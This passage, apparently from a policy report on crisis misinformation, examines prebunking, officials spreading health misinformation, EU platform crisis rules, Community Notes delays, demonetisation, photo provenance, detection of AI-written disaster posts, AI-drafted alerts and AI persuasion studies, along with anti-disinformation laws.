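Porter and Wood, and Carey and colleagues, tested corrections during the pandemic, but on people answering surveys at home over weeks. An evacuation would be a harder test, because a correction must arrive within minutes and the outcome that matters is whether people leave. A prebunking message before a storm is easier to test, because a county could send it to randomly chosen households in June and compare their departure times with those of other households in September.

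Governments have already tried prebunking in a military crisis. Three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American officials announced that Russia was planning to film a fake Ukrainian attack, with actors playing mourners, as an excuse for war. The announcement may have made later Russian claims less believable abroad. But officials did not publish their evidence, so the public had to trust them, and people who remembered the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 had a reason to doubt the warning.

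Prebunking is also riskier than correction if the authority is wrong, because it teaches people to reject a claim before they have seen evidence for it. A campaign in March 2020 against the "myth" that Covid-19 was airborne would have prepared people to dismiss a true claim. Teaching people to recognise manipulation techniques carries less of this risk, but Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow found that general warnings about fakes can make people doubt real footage.

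### When officials are the source

In a March 2026 essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Lisa Fazio, a psychologist at Vanderbilt University, wrote about health misinformation from the US Department of Health and Human Services under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-time opponent of vaccines. *How to counter health misinformation when it's coming from the top* (Stephens, 2026) reposted extracts from the essay. Drollette quotes her as writing that the department is "now run by conspiracy theorists" who believe that the public health system is hiding data on vaccine safety.

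The Trump administration dismantled the department's system for countering false health claims within days of taking office in January 2025, according to Waldman (2026), in *The Health Department Built a System to Fight Misinformation*. The CDC had begun the system in 2020. A report by Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2025) says that the administration suppressed a measles forecast during the country's worst outbreak in decades, and that a pause on communications held back the CDC's weekly bulletin on disease and death for the first time in its history. The staff were political opponents of the administration, but anyone can confirm the missed issues from the bulletin's publication dates. The Hospitalist's *In the Age of “Make America Healthy Again,” Universities Must Lead* adds that an official report on children's health cited studies that did not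 exist.

State governments are not inherently more reliable than the federal government. During a measles outbreak in Florida in early 2024, the state's surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, let parents decide whether to send unvaccinated children to affected schools, against CDC advice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disinformation is a public health crisis* (2024). The CDC was the better guide at that time. A system that depends on a single office for accurate information will eventually get bad information from it.

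Fazio therefore defines health misinformation as information that asserts or implies something inconsistent with the weight of accepted scientific evidence at the time, regardless of who contradicts whom. Under this definition, officials can spread misinformation, and even an accurate headline can be misinformation, such as one in 2021 that implied a vaccine had killed a doctor when investigators did not yet know why he had died. The definition works well for measles, which scientists have studied for decades. It is less useful in the first weeks of a new disease or the first hour after an explosion, when there is little accepted evidence to compare a claim with.

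A National Academies study on which Fazio worked identifies four points at which people can intervene: the supply of misinformation, the demand for it, its distribution, and its uptake by readers. Doctors' associations could, for example, publish their own vaccine advice, and newsrooms could change how they report a false official statement. The Journalist's Resource's *When public officials spread health misinformation, be quick to point it out* advises reporters to put the correction near the top of the story and to avoid false balance. DiResta (2026), in *Misinformation Studies Meets the Raw Milk Renaissance*, notes that the National Academies study appeared during Kennedy's confirmation hearings, just before the department that could have made most use of it came under new leadership.

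Fazio says that the exact effects of this misinformation on people's decisions are hard to quantify. She borrows a comparison with water dripping on a rock, where no single drop makes a visible difference.

Other authorities can partly replace one that fails, if they have time. In September 2025, California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue their own vaccine recommendations. This can work for measles, since parents have weeks to compare the advice. But some people will hear two official answers and conclude that nobody knows. Contradictions like this lengthen milling, the time people spend checking a warning before they act on it.

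People who have to evacuate have no time to compare sources. American counties and states can write their own phone alerts even if a federal agency issues no warning, but every alert still passes through FEMA's gateway. A county would need sirens, loudspeakers and local radio to warn people against federal wishes, and these would also help if the gateway failed.

In a nuclear accident, residents can check some official claims for themselves. After Fukushima, volunteers founded Safecast, which designed radiation meters and published the readings on an open map. People who distrusted the government could compare its figures with a neighbour's. Somebody could post a forged reading, but it would be hard to fake readings from a hundred meters in the same town. A meter doesn't show whether it is safer to leave or to stay indoors.

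## Platform rules, proof of origin and AI tools

Safecast's volunteers could publish a radiation reading without permission, but most people in a crisis get their information through a platform or chatbot whose operator decides what they see first. Legislators, camera makers and AI researchers have proposed ways to make that information more reliable. The three questions about speed, distrust and error apply to these measures too.

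### The European Union's crisis rules

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, has two articles about crises, which DSA Observatory's *The DSA's crisis approach* explains. Article 36 applies to the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A board on which each member state's regulator has one vote must first recommend action. The European Commission can then order a platform to assess whether it is contributing to the crisis, limit any contribution and report back. The platform chooses the measures, such as changing its recommendation algorithm or promoting trusted information. The measures can last up to three months.

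Article 48 covers voluntary protocols that platforms and authorities agree on in advance. A platform might promise to display official information prominently and name an emergency contact. A large platform that joins a protocol and then ignores it could eventually face a fine.

The Commission added Article 36 after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. That April, 38 civil society organisations objected that the draft let the Commission declare an emergency alone and keep it going indefinitely. The final text requires the board's recommendation and sets a time limit. But it still defines a crisis broadly, as "extraordinary circumstances" that seriously threaten public security or public health.

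The Commission appears never to have used the crisis mechanism in Article 36, though it has had opportunities. DFRLab's *As Israel and Hamas go to war* (2023) called the Israel-Hamas war the law's first public test in an international crisis. Instead of using the mechanism, Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, sent letters to Meta, X, TikTok and YouTube. Civil society groups objected in an open letter, Access Now's *Precise interpretation of the DSA matters*. MLex's *Platforms under DSA have to assess risks for electoral processes* (2025) reported that in January 2025 his successor, Henna Virkkunen, said the mechanism was available in special cases. Before Hungary's election in April 2026, the Commission turned to a separate rapid response system for elections, as reported in Brussels Signal's *EC launches DSA crackdown on ‘disinformation’ ahead of Hungary elections* (2026). One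 observer quoted there wanted to know who was checking the posts, which ones platforms were removing, and why.

In November 2025 the European Commission announced a protocol to help EU and national authorities coordinate faster during serious incidents. *EU's Democracy Shield Prioritizes Coordination With Tech Firms Over Enforcement* (Jahangir, 2025) noted that the wider plan relied mostly on voluntary measures. According to the Commission's *Press statement of the European Board for Digital Services* (2026), the board was still discussing the protocol's development a year later.

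Article 36 is too slow for a tsunami because it first requires a vote, a decision and an assessment by the platform. It could still help in an epidemic or a war. A protocol agreed beforehand could work within minutes if a national alert triggered it automatically.

A platform that stops recommending unverified videos of the danger zone protects even people who distrust officials, whereas promoting official advice helps only those willing to believe it and also spreads official mistakes. A platform that promoted health authorities' advice in March 2020 would have shown more people WHO's claim that Covid-19 was not airborne.

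### Crowd-sourced notes

Community Notes, the correction system on X, relies on volunteers rather than officials. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. An algorithm infers each rater's outlook from past ratings and displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This makes notes more credible to people who distrust the government, but a note about a divisive rumour may never be displayed because opposing raters don't agree on it.

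Published figures for the delay differ because they measure different intervals. Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, measured the time from when a note was written to its first verdict. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *The trust consensus paradox* measured the time between a misleading post and a visible note. Fortune (2025) reported another research group's average for notes that went live.

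| What was timed | Delay |
|---|---|
| Writing a note to first verdict, median (Purnell) | 6.0 hours for AI writers, 6.3 for people |
| Misleading post to visible note, median (ISD) | More than 15 hours |
| False post to visible note, average, Hurricanes Helene and Milton (ISD) | 46 hours |
| Time for a note to go live, average, 2025 (Fortune) | 14 days |

A few notes that take months pull the last average far above the medians.

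Posts get most of their views much sooner. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan estimated in 2023 that a typical tweet had received half its views within about 80 minutes. If the remaining views kept halving every 80 minutes, about 4% would be left after six hours and fewer than one in a thousand after 15. Viral posts last longer. If a viral post's remaining views halved every six hours, 18% would still be to come after 15 hours, so a note added then could help some later readers but not most of the people who see the post.

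Among about 40,000 posts from the spring of 2023, notes cut reposts made after they appeared by nearly half, but cut total reposts over a post's life by only about 12%.

Notes are one of the few measures that have been studied in real emergencies, and they performed poorly. ISD found that only 10% of the widely shared false claims it sampled about Hurricanes Helene and Milton received a visible note.

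X began letting AI accounts write Community Notes in 2025. Purnell found that they wrote 31,464 of the 423,915 notes between September 2025 and March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. Among notes that reached a verdict, raters approved 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the others. But the AI notes didn't reach a verdict any faster, because people still had to rate them. Purnell suggests sending raters first to notes by writers with good records. His employer, the R Street Institute, opposes European-style platform rules, and he uses the results to argue against them. Anyone can check his figures against X's public data.

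Even with faster rating, notes could still be wrong. In the first hour of a crisis, an AI note writer has as few verified facts as a chatbot, and could label a true report of a flooded road as false. About three in ten displayed notes later lose their "helpful" status, which is too late for anyone who has already acted on them.

### Stopping payments for viral posts

X pays some users according to the attention their posts receive, and advertising networks pay website owners. CETaS, a Turing Institute research centre, wants regulators to reduce the income from false crisis content, according to The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news*. X has taken some steps to do this. In 2023 it stopped paying for posts that receive a Community Note. In March 2026, days into the Iran war, it announced that users who posted unlabelled AI videos of armed conflict would lose their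 payments for 90 days, and permanently if they did it again.

Losing the money from one post is a weak deterrent when a fake costs almost nothing to make. Suppose a fake earns *R* if nobody catches it and costs *c* to make, and a user who is caught also loses future income *L*. Posting it stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught exceeds

(*R* − *c*) / (*R* + *L*).

If a fake earns $50 (*R*) and costs $1 to make (*c*), the platform would have to catch 98% of fakes to remove the expected profit when a caught user loses only the $50. If the user would also lose $500 of future income, catching 9% would be enough.

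In the first 48 hours of an emergency, a platform could suspend payments for every post about it, without having to judge posts individually. This would work immediately and regardless of whom people trusted. If the platform were wrong, it would do less damage than deletion because true posts would stay up. However, local reporters who rely on the payments would lose some income, and the suspension would not deter hostile states, extremists or people who believe what they are posting.

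No published trial shows how much suspending payments reduces false posts in an emergency. A platform could find out by suspending payments in a randomly chosen half of emergencies and comparing the number of false posts with the other half.

### Proving where a picture came from

Provenance, a verifiable record of where a file came from and how it was changed, lets people check a picture without relying on how real it looks. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. The standard uses a hash, a short code computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file.

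A camera that supports the standard signs a photograph as follows:

1. It records facts about the picture, such as the time and the model of camera.
2. It computes a hash of the image and combines it with those facts in a record called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret digital key and attaches a certificate showing who vouches for that key.
4. If someone later crops the picture in compatible software, the software adds a second signed manifest that describes the change and refers to the first.

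Software then checks the picture in reverse:

1. It computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the manifest. A mismatch means that the file has changed since signing.
2. It uses the public half of the key to confirm the signature.
3. It checks that the certificate comes from a recognised authority and that nobody has withdrawn it.
4. It shows the reader who signed the picture, when, and what edits the manifests record.

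These checks are quick enough for any decision window. They could be especially useful against old footage with a false caption, because a signed date would show that the footage is old.

A missing signature proves nothing while few cameras add one. Suppose half the flood photographs reaching a newsroom are genuine, no fake carries a valid camera signature, and a share *s* of the genuine ones do. The chance that an unsigned photograph is genuine is then

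(1 − *s*) / (2 − *s*).

This example assumes that half of all photographs of a disaster are genuine and that no fakes are signed. If 2% of the genuine photographs are signed, an unsigned photograph has a 49.5% chance of being genuine, almost the same as before anyone checked for a signature. If 95% are signed, the chance falls to about 5%. Leica released the first camera with built-in signing only in 2023, and Google's Pixel phones began signing photographs by default in 2025. Most people who photograph a disaster still use phones that don't sign their photographs.

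Signed manifests are also easily lost, because screenshots do not carry them and many platforms strip them from uploads. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with C2PA data to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was not real. A California law signed that year requires large platforms to show such data from January 2027.

A valid signature shows who signed a file but does not prove that its contents are true. Someone can produce a validly signed photo of a fake image by photographing it on a screen with a camera that signs its pictures. In 2025 a photographer showed how to make a Nikon camera sign an image it had not taken, and Nikon then suspended its signing service and withdrew the certificates.

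Emergency agencies could benefit from signed video sooner than the public. If a county signed every video it issued and told residents so beforehand, an unsigned video of the sheriff cancelling an evacuation would be suspicious. This would work only on platforms that kept the signatures, and only for residents or reporters who checked them.

### Detecting AI-written posts

Without a signature, responders might look for signs of AI in the post itself. Zhou and Zhan (2026), in *CrisisFake*, tested whether software can do this for short written posts about disasters. They took 3,000 genuine posts from nine disasters and made three further versions of each:

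- **Original:** the post as a person wrote it.
- **Proofread:** the same post after an AI had corrected only spelling, grammar and punctuation.
- **AI-written:** a new post that an AI wrote from a list of the original's facts.
- **Emotional:** the AI-written post with a short expression of fear, sadness, anger or hope added.

For example, in one original, the number of earthquake victims in Mexico had "grown up to 319". The proofread version changed this to "grown to", and the emotional version began with "A worrying development".

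Zhou and Zhan scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random AI post as more AI-like than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Fourteen combinations of detection methods and language models scored between 0.402 and 0.517, and a detector designed for social media scored 0.521. At its normal setting, that detector flagged 39.0% of the AI posts and 37.8% of the human ones. If 1,000 of 10,000 posts were AI-written, it would flag 390 AI posts and about 3,400 human ones.

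When the researchers set the fourteen combinations to flag few human posts, the best caught only 3.6% of the AI posts.

Training the social media detector on other disasters raised its score to 0.817. But a simple program using only seven surface features, such as hashtags and length, scored 0.784 at telling original posts from AI-written ones. Many of these differences came from how the dataset was built. After those differences were removed, the trained detector's score on the same comparison fell from 0.733 to 0.594.

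Proofreading genuine posts with AI left about half of them unchanged and shifted the detectors' scores for the rest only slightly. A survivor who uses AI to fix the spelling in a call for help is therefore not much more likely to be flagged, though the social media detector already flagged more than a third of human posts. Emotional wording had a larger effect, with one method catching 3.0% of an AI's plain posts and 1.1% of its emotional ones.

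The benchmark used old disasters and one AI model to write the posts. It tested only text, so it does not show how well detectors handle images or video. Zhou and Zhan advise against using text detectors to decide which reports responders see, and recommend checking claims against other evidence, such as location, images and the account's history. Knowing whether AI wrote a message also does not tell a rescue desk whether the emergency is real, since a person can invent one and a trapped survivor can ask a chatbot to write the message.

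Authorship matters even less to people who track rumours, because they need to know what a community is hearing, whoever wrote it. Chatham House, a British think tank, describes a WHO project with the UN's data laboratory that used speech-to-text software to analyse what people without internet access were saying. It gives no evidence that the project helped responders reach anyone sooner. Such tools could have picked up the story of the killer coffin in Ituri if callers had mentioned it on the radio. Tracking rumours can also reveal who is spreading them, which is dangerous where the police punish people for doing so.

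### Chatbots that decline and AI-drafted alerts

Chatbots made serious errors in several recent crises. CETaS proposes that, while an incident is unfolding, they display a pop-up saying that their answers are unreliable. The Independent does not report any test of the idea. People may ignore a general warning, or it may make them doubt correct answers too.

A more useful reply would show the current official alert, the time it was issued and where to look for the next one, and add nothing else. American alerts pass through FEMA's gateway in a format that software can read, so a chatbot could check whether an evacuation order was still in force. Companies can restrict answers on a sensitive subject, as Google did in 2024 when it stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering many election questions. But elections are scheduled, while a company would have to detect an earthquake and impose the restriction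 within minutes. The chatbot would also repeat any official mistake, as it would have done for 38 minutes during Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018.

AI can also help officials write alerts. In 2026 a county emergency manager in Alabama published an incorrect AI-made graphic of where Hurricane Isaias might bring high winds. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) reports that most agencies forbid staff to use generative AI but that experts think many already do. AI appeals to officials for its speed and clarity, since they tend to write in jargon and leave things out.

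*CrisiText* (Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to write more than 100,000 warnings for 13 kinds of crisis, based on FEMA's safety advice and expert guidance on wording. Two crisis communication experts reviewed 1,000 of the warnings and found that five gave wrong advice and 38 needed small edits. At that rate, about 30 of the 6,080 American alerts in Olson's study would have given wrong advice. Yet only 8.5% of those alerts contained all five recommended pieces of information, so AI drafts might still improve on current practice if someone checked them.

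The experts had no deadline, and no resident received the warnings in an emergency. An official with only 30 minutes might miss a fluent but dangerous sentence. Prepared templates save much of the same time without the risk of invented advice.

People may also trust an alert less if they know that AI drafted it. Altay and Gilardi found that labelling headlines as AI-generated lowered belief even in true ones. They tested news headlines, and a label may reduce trust less on a phone alert from a known sheriff. Agencies could test this safely by sending the same drill message with and without a line disclosing the use of AI, then comparing how many people follow its instructions.

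### Arguing people out of false beliefs

The best-known evidence that AI can correct false beliefs comes from DebunkBot. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. An AI model then argued against it with evidence tailored to their reasons, in three rounds lasting about eight minutes in total. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker reviewed a sample of 128 claims made by the AI and judged 127 true and one misleading.

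Later experiments found similar effects. Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested 955 people and found that the conversations worked equally well whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. This suggests that the evidence matters more than who presents it, which is encouraging for efforts to reach people who distrust officials.

The same ability can spread falsehoods. In 2026 Costello and colleagues reported experiments with 2,724 Americans in which an AI argued for or against a conspiracy theory that each participant was unsure about. The AI was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theories. A corrective conversation also reversed the new beliefs.

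Most of this research concerned established conspiracy theories, for which evidence was already available. Some of the same researchers also tested the method on a recent event, the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and reported that it lowered belief in conspiracy theories about the shooting. Participants in that experiment were not in danger, and the basic facts were public.

An evacuation would leave little time for such a conversation. In the earlier example, 22% of residents leave too late, and 33% would if everyone spent another eight minutes talking to a chatbot. The conversation would be worth the time only for someone who would otherwise stay at home. In an epidemic, eight minutes is a short time to spend persuading someone to seek care, so a trial there would be more informative.

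### Laws against false information

Governments can also punish people who spread falsehoods. Chatham House reports that during the pandemic, the UN human rights chief Michelle Bachelet criticised 12 Asian countries, including China, India and the Philippines, for using emergency or anti-disinformation laws to restrict expression or stifle criticism of their response. It describes similar trends in Iran, Turkey and Hungary.

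Suppressing claims that contradict officials is most dangerous when the officials are wrong. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues in a private chat group about patients with what he thought was SARS. Police made him sign a statement admitting that he had spread falsehoods. The disease was actually Covid-19, which was new, but his warning was right in substance. He died of Covid-19 in February 2020, and the police later withdrew the reprimand.

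China has since raised the penalties in a revised public order law that took effect on 1 January 2026. Police can detain people for five to ten days for deliberately spreading rumours or falsely reporting disasters and epidemics, and can also fine them up to 1,000 yuan (about $140), twice the previous maximum. The law may deter people from posting AI-made pictures of an earthquake, but it may also deter another doctor from sending a warning, and nobody can count the warnings withheld.

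Supporters of regulation reply that narrow, time-limited and published rules reduce the risk. A rule could cover only specific claims that affect safety, such as a fake cancellation of an evacuation order. It could expire after 72 hours unless a court renewed it, and require the authority to publish every intervention and the reasons for it. It could also make platforms slow a post's spread or attach a correction instead of deleting it, so a true report would stay online if an official wrongly judged it false. Chatham House adds that the platforms' failure to contain disinformation helped governments justify harsher controls, so doing nothing also has risks for free speech.

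Correction orders are milder than removal orders, but they could still be misused. Singapore's 2019 law lets ministers order a correction notice beside a post that stays visible, or order the post's removal, and the people they have corrected include opposition politicians. Independent courts and a free press make limits on such powers effective, but countries whose governments are most likely to misuse the powers tend to have neither.
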